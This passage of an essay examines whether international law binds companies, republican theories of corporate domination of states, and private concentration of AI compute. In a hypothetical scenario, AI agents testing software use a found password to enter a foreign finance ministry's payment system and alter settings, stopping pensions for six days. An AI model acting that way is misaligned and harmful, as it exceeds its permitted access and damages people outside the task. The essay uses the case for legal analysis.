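The Supreme Court avoided this question in 2013, when it dismissed *Kiobel* because the alleged wrongs had happened in Nigeria and lacked a strong enough connection to the United States for the statute to apply. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018) it held by five votes to four that foreign companies cannot be sued under the statute. About 6,000 people had accused a Jordanian bank of moving money for groups that carried out attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Jordan had called the case a serious affront to its sovereignty, and the majority feared further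 friction of this kind. Sovereign equality therefore helped to protect the bank from suit, because its home state had objected.

In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), six men from Mali sued Nestlé's American subsidiary and Cargill, saying that traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. The companies bought cocoa from the farms and provided them with money and training. The Court dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had linked them to the United States only through general business decisions made there. But in separate opinions, five of the nine justices rejected the idea that American companies are immune. A few claims have got further. In November 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered the military contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison.

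The case closest to AI is *Cisco Systems v. Doe*. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, allege that Cisco designed parts of China's Golden Shield surveillance network in California, knowing that the police would use it to find and torture them. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed in 2023. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether the Alien Tort Statute, or a later law on torture victims, allows claims against those who only helped someone else commit the wrong. Because that question is about the reach of American statutes, a ruling for Cisco would not establish that international law permits a company to help a government torture people.

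Canada's Supreme Court came closer to recognising direct duties in *Nevsun Resources v. Araya* (2020). Eritrean workers alleged that their government's military service programme had forced them to work at a gold mine majority-owned by Nevsun, a British Columbia company. Nevsun asked the court to dismiss the claims based on customary international law. Five of the nine judges refused, because it was not "plain and obvious" that this law could never bind a company. They reasoned that it is part of Canadian law and that some of its prohibitions, including the one on slavery, already apply to private people. The dissenters replied that a prohibition on slavery does not by itself create a right to compensation from a company. Nevsun settled later that year, so no court decided whether it had broken international law.

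An investment tribunal went further in theory in *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016). Urbaser, a Spanish company, was a shareholder in a water concession in greater Buenos Aires that failed after Argentina's financial crisis. It brought a claim under an investment treaty, and Argentina counterclaimed that the investors had violated the human right to water by not building the network they had promised. The arbitrators found that they could hear the counterclaim and that a company can have obligations under international law. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which no "group or person" may act to destroy the rights of others. But they rejected the counterclaim because only the state had a duty to supply water under human rights law, while the investors' promise to build the network came from the concession contract.

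In these decisions, several judges accept that international law can prohibit a company from taking part in slavery, torture or similar crimes. None of the cases establishes that a company must protect people's rights more generally. *Urbaser* is the only one in which a government accused a company of breaking international law.

### When the home state is responsible

A state harmed by a foreign company can instead bring its claim against the company's home state. It must then show either that the company's conduct is attributable to the home state or that the home state failed to exercise due diligence.

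The rules on attribution are usually taken from a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Three of them matter for companies. Under Article 5, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the law has given the company governmental powers and it was using them. A private prison operator is the standard example, and the Dutch East India Company would be an older one. Under Article 8, conduct counts if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, conduct counts if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The International Court of Justice found in 1980 that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran.

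Control under Article 8 is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels and helped to choose their targets. It did not attribute the rebels' crimes to the United States, because there was no proof that the United States had controlled the operations in which they were committed. Licensing a company, owning shares in it or buying most of what it sells is weaker evidence of control than the support the United States gave the contras. An AI developer with large defence contracts therefore does not act for its home state in the rest of its business.

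Due diligence requires a weaker connection between the state and the company, because the state is responsible for its own failure, not for the company's act. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to compensate the United States for fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia that damaged farms in Washington State. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania was liable for the deaths of 44 British sailors in a minefield because nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing. But the Court added that control of territory does not by itself prove that a government knew what happened there.

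The Court applied this approach to private business in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures necessary to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The possible wrong is the state's own failure to regulate, not the emissions as such, so nobody has to attribute an oil company's emissions to the state. The opinion is not binding, and the judges based it on climate treaties, customary environmental law and decades of agreed science. A government complaining about a foreign AI company would have to show that a comparable duty to regulate AI exists.

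### AI agents disrupt a foreign ministry

Suppose a company in state A runs AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. While testing software for a customer, the agents find a working password and enter the payment system of state B's finance ministry. They change settings there, and B cannot pay pensions for six days. Nobody at the company intended this. A's government learns of it on the second day, when B's ambassador complains.

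The agents have broken no law, because they are not legal persons. The company has probably broken no rule of international law either. The prohibition on intervening in another state's affairs binds states, and the narrow duties that judges have discussed in cases like *Nevsun* concern crimes such as slavery. B's criminal law almost certainly prohibits unauthorised access to the ministry's computers, but such offences usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove here. B's best claim against the company is for negligence. B could sue in its own courts, but if the company has no assets there, B would need A's courts to enforce the judgment. B could also sue in A as an ordinary plaintiff.

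B will find it harder to blame A for the intrusion itself. Article 5 does not apply because A had not given the company governmental powers for this work. Article 8 does not apply because A did not know about the test and so neither instructed nor controlled it. Article 11 would apply only if A adopted the disruption as its own, and defending the company in public would not be enough. Even if the intrusion were attributed to A, B would have to show that A broke a rule. Unlawful intervention requires coercion, which an accident does not involve. B could argue that the damage violated its sovereignty, but governments disagree on whether a separate rule of that kind applies to computer networks, and Britain said in 2018 that it does not.

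The remaining question is due diligence. A did not know what the agents were doing until the ambassador complained. B could argue, by analogy with the climate opinion, that A should already have required developers to contain and monitor their agents, but this extends the law well beyond what states have accepted. After the complaint, A meets its duty if it orders the company to stop the agents that afternoon. B has a much better case if A waits until the sixth day because the company is important to its economy.

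States disagree about whether a binding duty of due diligence applies to harmful use of computer networks from their territory. France and Germany accept that it does, while other governments, including the United States, have doubted it. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states not knowingly allow such use for "internationally wrongful acts", and the General Assembly later welcomed the group's report. But the recommendation is voluntary, and it is unclear whether a company's act can be internationally wrongful if the company owed nobody an international duty.

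If A breached its duty, B can demand that A stop the agents, promise to prevent a repetition, and pay for the damage that its delay caused. To be paid, B would have to prove that prompt action would have avoided the damage. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but awarded Bosnia no compensation, because it was not sufficiently certain that Serbia could have averted the genocide. B could also take countermeasures, meaning proportionate steps that would normally break its obligations to A, such as suspending part of a trade agreement. B has no right to take countermeasures if A acted promptly. No international court can hear the case without A's consent.

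The disruption of the first day and a half therefore involves no clear breach of international law. B can ban the company, but it may prefer not to if B's hospitals run on the company's cloud service.

### The case for direct duties

A direct duty would fill this gap by making the company answerable for the intrusion regardless of what A knew. It would also correct the imbalance left by investment treaties. Rusca reports that the Geneva campaigners call the combination of strong international protection for investors and weak remedies for everyone else an "architecture of impunity". A direct duty would still apply where the host government is too weak to enforce its own law, or where it profits from the abuse, as Liberian officials did from the labour on Firestone's plantations.

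Duties under international law would not automatically raise companies' status. The Nuremberg tribunal held individuals responsible for international crimes without making them the equals of states. The objection to such duties is that anyone bound by international law becomes a subject of it and may ask for a part in making it. This risk is greater with wide duties than with narrow ones. In its 2021 policy, Meta promises that where local law conflicts with human rights, it will honour human rights as far as it can. In a case about posts on the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, the Oversight Board was especially concerned about removing content in countries with weak protection for free expression. Shany describes this as a reversal of roles, in which the company corrects the state.

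That may well help a dissident, but it also lets a foreign company decide which of a country's laws should be obeyed, a power that no other state has under sovereign equality. A company has much less reason to claim this power if its duty is not to harm people than if its duty is to protect them from their government.

Ruggie's worry that governments would leave their own duties to companies is harder to dismiss. A ministry that failed to inspect a factory would want to point to the owner's international obligations. But the law often makes two parties responsible for the same harm, and a treaty could provide that a company's duty never reduces a state's, as the Guiding Principles already do for companies' responsibility to respect human rights. The League's inquiry into Liberia shows the opposite danger, because it put the whole duty on a government that depended on the company.

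Some critics add that no court could enforce direct duties. No international court has general jurisdiction over companies, but some specialized courts can hear cases involving them. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a chamber of the sea tribunal in Hamburg can hear disputes between the International Seabed Authority and companies with contracts to mine the deep seabed. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a UN-backed criminal court, convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000. National courts can do more. Britain's Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining group Vedanta in London in 2019, and a Dutch appeals court held Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for oil spills in 2021. Both rulings relied on ordinary negligence law rather than on duties under international law.

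Stricter liability for home states might fill the gap better than duties for companies. Under the space treaties of 1967 and 1972, a state is internationally responsible for what its private companies do in space. It must also pay for damage on the ground from an object it launched, even if nobody was at fault. A similar rule for AI agents would let B claim from A without proving attribution or knowledge, which would give A a strong reason to supervise its developers. But the home states of the leading developers would have to agree. The space powers accepted such liability when only governments were launching anything, and the developers' home states have little more reason to accept it now than the home states of ITT and the oil companies had to accept a binding code.

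The case for direct duties is therefore strong for grave crimes, because the prohibition already covers private people and it would be odd to exempt companies. Beyond those crimes, the better argument is the practical one that companies' home states will not act. But those same states would have to consent to a treaty imposing direct duties. The alternative is for such duties to emerge slowly through custom and court decisions.

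### What a company would owe a state

Even a successful human rights treaty would do little for the finance ministry in B, because the duties under discussion in Geneva protect people. A pensioner who went six days without income might have a claim, but B would have none for losing control of its own payments. If sovereignty belongs to the political community, as Roth argues, that community has also been wronged, and its government is the obvious body to claim on its behalf.

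The draft Norms of 2003 did include such duties, in a section on respect for national sovereignty. Companies had to recognise the authority of the countries where they operated and respect those countries' development aims and social policies. Under the OECD's voluntary guidelines, multinational companies should stay out of improper involvement in local politics. For companies that supply AI and cloud services, the closest equivalents would be duties not to enter or disrupt public systems without permission, not to use a service as leverage over public decisions, and to give notice before withdrawing a service the state cannot quickly replace.

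The duty not to intrude is the easiest to defend, because most countries' criminal law already imposes it on everyone. A duty to keep supplying is much harder to defend, because governments sometimes want the service for bad purposes. Suppose Cisco had discovered what the Chinese police were doing with its equipment and had stopped maintaining it. The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* would say it owed them at least that much, but a duty to keep supplying the state would have forbidden it to stop. Requiring notice would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because three months' notice is reasonable for a hospital system but not for a torturer. Any such duty would need an exception for serious abuse, and someone other than the supplier would have to decide when the exception applied.

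A state would also need somewhere to bring its claim. Argentina could argue its case in *Urbaser* only because the investors had started the arbitration. A government can avoid this problem by writing the duties and an arbitration clause into its contract with the supplier, much as the oil companies in Libya used their contracts to protect themselves against the state. But the supplier has to agree to those terms, and the states that most need them usually have the least bargaining power.

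## Domination by companies in political theory, 2009 to 2025

A government with only one possible supplier is in a weak position even if the supplier honors every contract. It may drop a tax that the supplier would dislike, or accept worse terms, without being threatened. International law offers no remedy for this, but one school of political theory treats it as a loss of freedom and calls it domination. The school is called republican because it takes its idea of freedom from the Roman republic. The philosopher Philip Pettit did most to revive it in the 1990s, and he and others later extended it from individuals to whole countries.

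### Power that nobody has to use

In the interview *What Is Republicanism?* (geopolitique.eu, 2024), Pettit uses slavery to explain the idea. Roman thinkers considered a slave unfree even if an easygoing master let him do as he liked for years, because he still had a master. A citizen was free because the law protected him from having a master in the central choices of his life.

An agent is dominated when another has the power to interfere with it at will and it does not control that power. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving the person who has to choose. Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, takes three conditions for domination from Pettit's early work. One agent dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, can do so at will and with impunity, and can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make.

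It is also possible to interfere with people without dominating them. Ulysses' sailors did this when they tied him to the mast, because they were following his own wishes. A state that taxes its citizens does not dominate them if they control the terms on which it acts. Pettit's test for this control is whether people can attribute an unwelcome decision, such as a new prison in their neighbourhood, to bad luck rather than to a hostile or partial will. Freedom requires protection only for a set of basic liberties, such as speech, religion and choice of work, that everyone can enjoy at once. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

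### Peoples as well as persons

Pettit applied this idea to whole peoples in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) and later reworked the argument in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*. He reasons that citizens who control their state act through it as a single agent, which outsiders can dominate. He counts stronger states, terrorist networks, transnational churches, agencies such as the International Monetary Fund, and multinational companies among these outsiders. A company might threaten to move abroad, leaving people out of work, unless the government cuts corporation tax or relaxes environmental rules.

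Pettit thinks the domination of a state, as a corporate body, matters only because of how it affects the citizens. If a company can stop a state from passing certain laws, the citizens do not fully control their state, however fair their elections are. A limit that the state accepts by treaty is different, because the state has endorsed it.

Just as a person needs protection only in the basic liberties, a people needs it only in certain choices. Enroth, in *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, quotes the 2010 article's term for these choices, "international basic liberties", and Pettit later called them sovereign liberties. They do not include attacking other peoples, overfishing shared seas or oppressing one's own population. Pettit leaves the full list to long debate among states. By his test, peoples have enough protection if their representatives can speak frankly to one another and to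 non-state bodies, without anyone having to plead or being able to give orders.

He proposes that states agree on the sovereign liberties, build an effective system of international law to protect them, and guard against companies that exploit countries' desire for investment. He also wants weak states to form their own alliances, because strong states may have too much influence over international agencies. For example, countries rich in minerals could jointly set environmental terms for the mining companies they now compete to attract. Countries that buy AI services could similarly agree on the contract terms they will accept.

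Pettit addresses these proposals to states, international agencies and non-governmental organisations, but not to companies, which he treats as a danger to contain. The proposals for direct duties would instead make companies themselves responsible for respecting a people's independence.

### When markets narrow a state's choices

In *Two conceptions of state sovereignty and their implications for global institutional design* (2012), Miriam Ronzoni, a political theorist at Manchester, criticises other theorists for treating sovereignty mainly as negative, meaning freedom from interference by other states. She emphasises positive sovereignty, a state's ability to solve problems at home and make meaningful choices on national issues. The law of sovereign equality mostly protects negative sovereignty. A government might be fully free from interference by other states and still be unable to run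 its hospitals without a foreign cloud company.

Ronzoni developed this view with Cécile Laborde in *What is a Free State?* (2016). According to *Taking back control*, they start from an early modern slogan that people can be free only in a free state. They conclude, as *Free states for free citizens!?* summarises it, that states need international institutions to keep them from dominating one another, but that states must control those institutions. Republican cosmopolitans disagree, and some favour a world federation.

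Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, explains how companies come to dominate states. A company with suppliers in poor countries can press governments there to keep labour standards low or ignore violations. It can also threaten to leave countries with stronger protections. Often it does not have to make the threat, because governments anticipate what it might do and adjust their policies first. A country in this position may hold regular elections while its most important decisions are in practice made elsewhere.

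This part of the theory fits AI suppliers best and is also the hardest to prove. A government that abandons a tax may have feared a company's reaction or decided that the tax was a bad idea, and in either case it will probably give the second reason publicly. Ronzoni calls her own sketch a blunt oversimplification, and applying it to a particular government would require that government's internal papers or testimony from officials.

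Ronzoni proposes that peoples remain separate but govern together on the matters that threaten their freedom. For instance, they might agree to limit the movement of capital so that no country has to do it alone. She compares the solidarity this requires to that of striking workers, who act together because they share a problem they cannot solve separately. She opposes a world government, which she thinks would be too distant for citizens to control.

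She acknowledges that some countries, such as tax havens, benefit from the present arrangement. The home states of AI companies also benefit, through tax revenue and influence abroad, so most of the solidarity would have to come from dependent states. But these states also have reasons not to cooperate, since each may hope to attract the data centre that its neighbour turned away.

### Whether market power is domination

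Gerald Gaus, a classical liberal philosopher, objected in 2003 that Pettit's theory appears to condemn ordinary competition. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, almost any rich company might seem to dominate someone. For example, a shop that can ruin its rival by cutting prices has the power to interfere with it.

Taylor shares Pettit's idea of freedom but denies that competitive markets threaten it. He accepts that a monopoly or a sole employer can dominate people. His example is Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated the labour market from the late nineteenth century. A worker who has no other employer to go to is at the mercy of the managers. But if many firms are hiring, even a firm that can dismiss people without giving a reason does not dominate its staff, because they can leave. Taylor cites Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred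 or a thousand customers does not depend absolutely on any one of them.

On Taylor's view, a company does not dominate a country merely because it is rich or bargains well. If a ministry could buy much the same AI model from any of six companies, none of them dominates it. Taylor would probably also distrust an alliance of buyers, because he opposes letting strong unions and employers' associations balance each other and wants governments to break up concentrated power on both sides of the market. That advice works badly for a small state, which has no authority to break up a foreign company and may have no bargaining power except in alliance with others.

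In *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, Jaarte argues that competition can leave domination in place. Suppose a new government promises higher corporate taxes, and hundreds of investors, without consulting one another, prepare to move their money abroad. The government foresees a recession and drops the plan. No single investor could have forced this decision. Pettit holds that a dominating party must be an agent, either a person or an organised body. The investors as a group are neither, so by Pettit's definition nobody has dominated the country.

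Jaarte uses a smaller case to show what seems wrong with this result. Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river where Bart fishes. The waste from one plant is harmless, but the waste from both would poison the fish. Each owner independently offers not to dump waste if Bart pays $1,000 a month. Bart can choose which owner to pay, but he has to pay one. Jaarte concludes that an unorganised group dominates someone if its members share a tendency to act in a way that interferes with that person's basic liberties, and that person has no control over it.

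A ministry that could choose among six AI companies is in much the same position as Bart if all six would refuse to serve a country that taxed them heavily. But Jaarte's definition is narrower than Pettit's in one respect. A single master dominates by being able to interfere, whereas an unorganised group dominates only if its members are disposed to interfere. Otherwise everyone would be dominated by every crowd that might turn on them. By this definition, the six companies do not dominate the country just because they might all refuse to serve it some day.

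Jaarte is less persuasive in answering the point that competition may leave investors no choice but to move their money, because rivals in low-tax countries would otherwise drive them out of business. Jaarte replies that a murderer is still a murderer even if someone else would have killed the victim a second later. Jaarte adds that investors who cause a recession by leaving signal to other citizens that they are entitled to bring down the economy, while a recession caused by competition carries no such message. People who lose their jobs may not notice the difference between the two recessions. A single AI supplier does not raise this problem, because its board and chief executive can decide to do otherwise.

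### The argument that sovereign equality has lost its point

Critics of sovereign equality can use the idea of domination to make their most serious charge precise:

1. The point of sovereign equality is to protect a people's self-government from outside domination.
2. Sovereign equality binds only states.
3. Companies can now dominate peoples.
4. Therefore, sovereign equality has lost its point.

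Roth's defence of sovereignty supports the claim that sovereign equality is meant to protect self-government, but the rule also protects dictatorships. In Pettit's 2010 account, only a state that represents its people has a valid claim against outside domination. Either the rule has other purposes too, or it protects many states that lack self-government. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes Pettit's restriction. If unrepresentative states also have a valid claim, the rule fits its purpose better.

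Sovereign equality has also never ended domination among states. France has a duty not to coerce San Marino, but it still has the power to. By Pettit's standard, a prohibition that a strong state can break with little risk reduces domination without removing it. It is more accurate to say that sovereign equality is partly meant to reduce the domination of peoples by other states.

The rule binds only states, but it still helps a government deal with companies. San Marino may tax, regulate or expel a French company on its territory, and France may not use coercion to stop it. The rule also prohibits a company's home state from giving it the kind of help ITT sought against Allende.

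The claim that companies can dominate peoples holds for some companies and some public functions. A firm that runs a country's pension payments has power over something far more important than a firm whose software drafts press releases does. Regulation by the firm's home state does not remove that power. An American company may follow American law and still dominate a foreign people, because the law need not make the company consider their interests and they have no say in the law. Pettit makes a similar point about a benevolent colonial government, which may protect its subjects from one another while dominating all of them.

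Even if all three premises were true as written, the conclusion would not follow. They describe a danger that the rule of sovereign equality does not cover, but failing to cover one danger does not make a rule pointless against others. The premises would support the charge that the rule is incomplete, because sovereign equality alone would not be enough to protect self-government.

A critic needs a further premise to show that the rule is pointless. It could be that companies already control so much that a hostile state could take nothing more, but this is hard to believe of any country that still has its own police and courts and that a neighbour could invade.

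A more plausible premise is that sovereign equality helps companies to dominate. It allows each home state to refuse a treaty on company conduct, and it helped to protect Arab Bank from suit in the United States. If such effects outweighed the protection the rule gives, the rule would defeat its own purpose. But a dependent state relies on the same rule when it passes laws against the company. The critic would have to show that this state would gain more from the companies' home states losing their equality than it would suffer from losing its own.

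The result changes if the rule's purpose is peace. A supplier with a hold over a finance ministry could stop pensions without threatening a border or moving an army. Company power would matter only if it made war between states more likely, for example because a company in a dispute called on its home state, as the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company did in 1951. In that case the smaller country needs the restraint on states that the rule already provides, so even the charge that the rule is incomplete is mostly unfounded.

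If the point of sovereign equality is to protect consent, the charge that it is incomplete still holds in a milder form, because it protects a state's legal right to refuse a treaty but not its practical ability to do so. A company cannot impose a treaty on a state, but it can make refusal very damaging. The law of treaties voids an agreement that a state made under an unlawful threat of force, but not one that it made because it feared losing its cloud service.

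### A test for suppliers

Pettit's three conditions and Taylor's point about exit suggest a way to find out whether a particular company dominates a particular state. The test applies to one public function at a time, such as paying pensions or running hospital records:

1. Can the supplier withdraw or alter the service at will?
2. Can the state replace the service in time?
3. Can the state contest the decision before someone with the power to overrule the supplier?

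The supplier dominates the state in that function if it can withdraw or change the service at will and the state can neither replace the service in time nor contest the decision.

A company's power to alter a service it supplies is easy to overlook. A company could update a model that screens benefit claims and change whom the model flags for investigation, and the ministry might not notice for months. The company would lose this power if the ministry ran its own copy of the model on its own machines, where the company could not reach it, though the ministry might still need the company for newer versions.

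Whether a state can replace a service in time depends on how long the state can manage without it. Suppose a ministry needs nine months to move its pension system to another supplier. Its contract guarantees 30 days' notice, and its staff could make payments by hand for another two weeks. Pensioners would go unpaid for about seven and a half months. If the ministry kept a standby system it could start within ten days, the same contract would leave no gap.

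A rival company counts as a replacement only if it would take the work. Jaarte's argument about unorganised groups applies here, since a second supplier does not help if it would refuse for the same reasons as the first. Two suppliers with the same home state are also not fully independent, because one order from that state's government could stop both. Part of the dominating power would then belong to that state, which is bound by sovereign equality.

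The right to contest a supplier's decision gives little protection if it produces only damages three years later. The prospect of paying damages may discourage the supplier from cutting off service, but it does not get pensions paid if the supplier does so anyway. A court or arbitrator that can order the supplier to continue within days gives much stronger protection. An appeal to the supplier's own staff gives almost none, because the supplier still makes the final decision.

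A state can therefore depend on a company without being dominated by it. The state cannot quickly replace what it buys, but it may have a contract that prevents sudden withdrawal and a tribunal that will enforce that contract. Governments can also strengthen their position, usually at some cost, by paying for a standby system or negotiating a longer notice period.

The test misses some kinds of company power, including lobbying and influence over public opinion. It also misses Pettit's example of an employer who threatens to move abroad, because that employer supplies the state with nothing. Some power that many people would welcome counts as domination under the test, such as a supplier's power to cut off a secret police force. On Pettit's account, domination depends on the position of the citizens, who control neither the police nor the company. If the company cuts the police off, the citizens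 may be safer, but they still depend on what the company decides.

### Control and legitimate authority

A dispute over phone apps during the Covid-19 pandemic shows how the test applies when a company uses its power for a good purpose. Roberts (2024), in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, recounts that governments wanted apps to record who had been near an infected person. Apps on iPhones and Android phones did not work well together, and the platforms' rules stopped an app from sending Bluetooth signals once it was closed. In May 2020 Apple and Google released a shared contact-tracing system designed to prevent health authorities from building a central database of infections. Britain and Germany had trouble developing their own effective apps and accepted the companies' design. France found the limits on data too restrictive and used its own app.

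Apple and Google could change the rules on their phones at will, and no government could replace its citizens' phones during a pandemic. A new law or a lawsuit might have forced a change, but probably too late to help. By the three-part test, the companies dominated these governments in the design of contact-tracing apps, although they used their power to protect privacy. France could refuse the companies' system, but its app still had to run on their phones.

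Roberts asks whether companies are entitled to this kind of control. Roberts objects to how many writers use "digital sovereignty" to mean control over digital technology, whoever has it. Sovereignty has traditionally meant authority, or legitimate control, and Roberts argues that calling any powerful company sovereign ignores the duties that come with sovereignty. Control is legitimate only if the people it affects consent to it. They can consent through input, such as voting or holding decision-makers to account, or through output, meaning results that serve public needs.

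Roberts tests this idea on the control that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft have over AI. These companies supply models that other businesses build on and decide questions of value, such as what counts as hate speech in a model's output. They also try to influence government rules, and technology companies spent more than €113 million lobbying the European Union in 2023. These five companies would have a good claim to sovereignty if it meant only control.

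The companies' claim to legitimacy through input is weak. A small and unrepresentative group of people makes the decisions. Users accept the terms and conditions, but often because they have no real alternative or switching is too hard, so their acceptance does not show that they think the company's authority is justified. Some of the people most affected are not users. When a police force buys software to predict who will commit crimes, the people it profiles have not consented. Companies have asked the public how AI should behave, but mostly in small exercises that left their core business practices unchanged. Roberts also doubts that internal checks work when they conflict with commercial interests, and cites the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

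The companies do better on output legitimacy, since their products have helped with education, health care and access to information. But Roberts also lists discrimination in hiring, loss of privacy, and disinformation that contributed to ethnic violence. Popularity doesn't establish legitimacy either. Uber's customers have opposed regulation of the company, but platforms often use investors' money to keep prices low until competitors have gone, then change the terms. Roberts concludes that the large technology companies are only "quasi-sovereigns" over AI, because they control it without enough legitimacy.

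Roberts accepts that only states are sovereign in the constitutional sense, but uses the word to mean a share of legitimate control over a particular technology, so this conclusion does not give companies any part of a state's legal status. The argument is weaker in its treatment of output. Roberts allows that authoritarian governments may base their claim to control technology on what they deliver, without democratic input. If good results can count in a government's favour, a company with a better record could in principle earn the same standing. Pettit would reject this for governments and companies alike, because a benevolent despot who produces excellent results is still a despot.

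The two accounts therefore recommend somewhat different remedies. Roberts calls for outside audits, disclosure requirements and closer government oversight. A ministry could learn from an audit that a supplier has altered its model, but the audit would not let it reverse the change. Oversight would let the ministry reverse the change if the supplier obeyed, but a state can hardly enforce a law against a company whose service it cannot do without.

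## How much of frontier AI is in private hands, 2022 to 2026

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, and companies make nearly all of the most capable models. Governments own far less of either, though they control the land, electricity and law that the companies rely on. A company's power over a state depends on what the state buys from it and how soon the state could get the same thing elsewhere.

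### Who owns the compute and who uses it

The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and data centres. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022.

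No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI starts with chip makers' sales, estimated from company earnings and analysts' figures. It then assigns the chips to buyers using the companies' own disclosures and press reports of large purchases. To compare different chips, it converts each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on how many simple calculations it can do per second. One of Google's recent chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch aims to show who controls the chips, so it may assign a data centre to one company even if outside investors own part of it.

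In a separate Epoch AI database of more than 500 large clusters of AI chips, the private share of computing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, which leaves at most a fifth for governments and universities. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, and private ones by 2.7. At those rates, the public share would drop from 20 to about 14 per cent in one more year. The database may be missing secret government clusters, but these would have to contain a great deal of hardware to reverse the result.

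Some of the best-known AI developers own few chips. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five of them were using in December 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
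| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

A government that relies on Anthropic's Claude therefore also relies on Amazon and Google, even if it has no contract with either. The overlap is growing, since SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

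### Where the chips and the models are

In May 2025, Epoch AI counted known AI clusters and found about three-quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. This count is the source of the often-repeated figure that the two countries hold 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. The figure appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article on states that have no frontier developer, repeats it.

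Newer estimates are lower. In October 2026 Epoch AI published figures based on customs records, which cover most of the trade because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else, nearly twice as much as the older figure implies, though some of the difference may come from the change of method. China's share is uncertain because Epoch's estimates of the compute smuggled there by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

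The American share is still rising. It reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington.

Location is a poor guide to control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's cluster database, notes that customers can use many clusters remotely through the cloud. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record where the companies in each have their headquarters and where they do the work. Swiss companies hold positions in nine elements, but only one of those positions is in Switzerland. Vietnam has four positions on its territory, including chip assembly and testing, but Vietnamese companies hold only one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's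 headquarters nor the place where it does the work proves that a government controls the activity.

Models are even more concentrated than compute. Woodward and Rogoyski write that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China. CNAS makes a similar claim based on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. These votes are a rough measure of ability, but the gap is too wide for the choice of measure to matter much. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), about two-thirds of the national models that other countries have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

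### Market value and spending

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day with a market value of about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. That is close to Australia's annual gross domestic product (GDP) of about $1.8 trillion, but the two figures measure different things. GDP is the value of one year's production, while market value is today's price for all the profits investors expect. Comparing them doesn't show which is bigger, just as comparing the price of one person's flat with a neighbour's salary doesn't show who is richer.

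Anthropic's value is a stock, so the comparable figure for Australia is its national wealth, or everything Australians own. National wealth in rich countries is usually several times annual output, so Anthropic's value would be a modest fraction of Australia's. GDP is a flow, and Australia's can be compared with Anthropic's value added, which is roughly its revenue minus what it buys from other companies, including the compute it rents.

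Market value also changes much faster than the size of an economy. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week and were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December. The company's implied value therefore rose from under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in roughly two weeks, but its power over others did not grow comparably.

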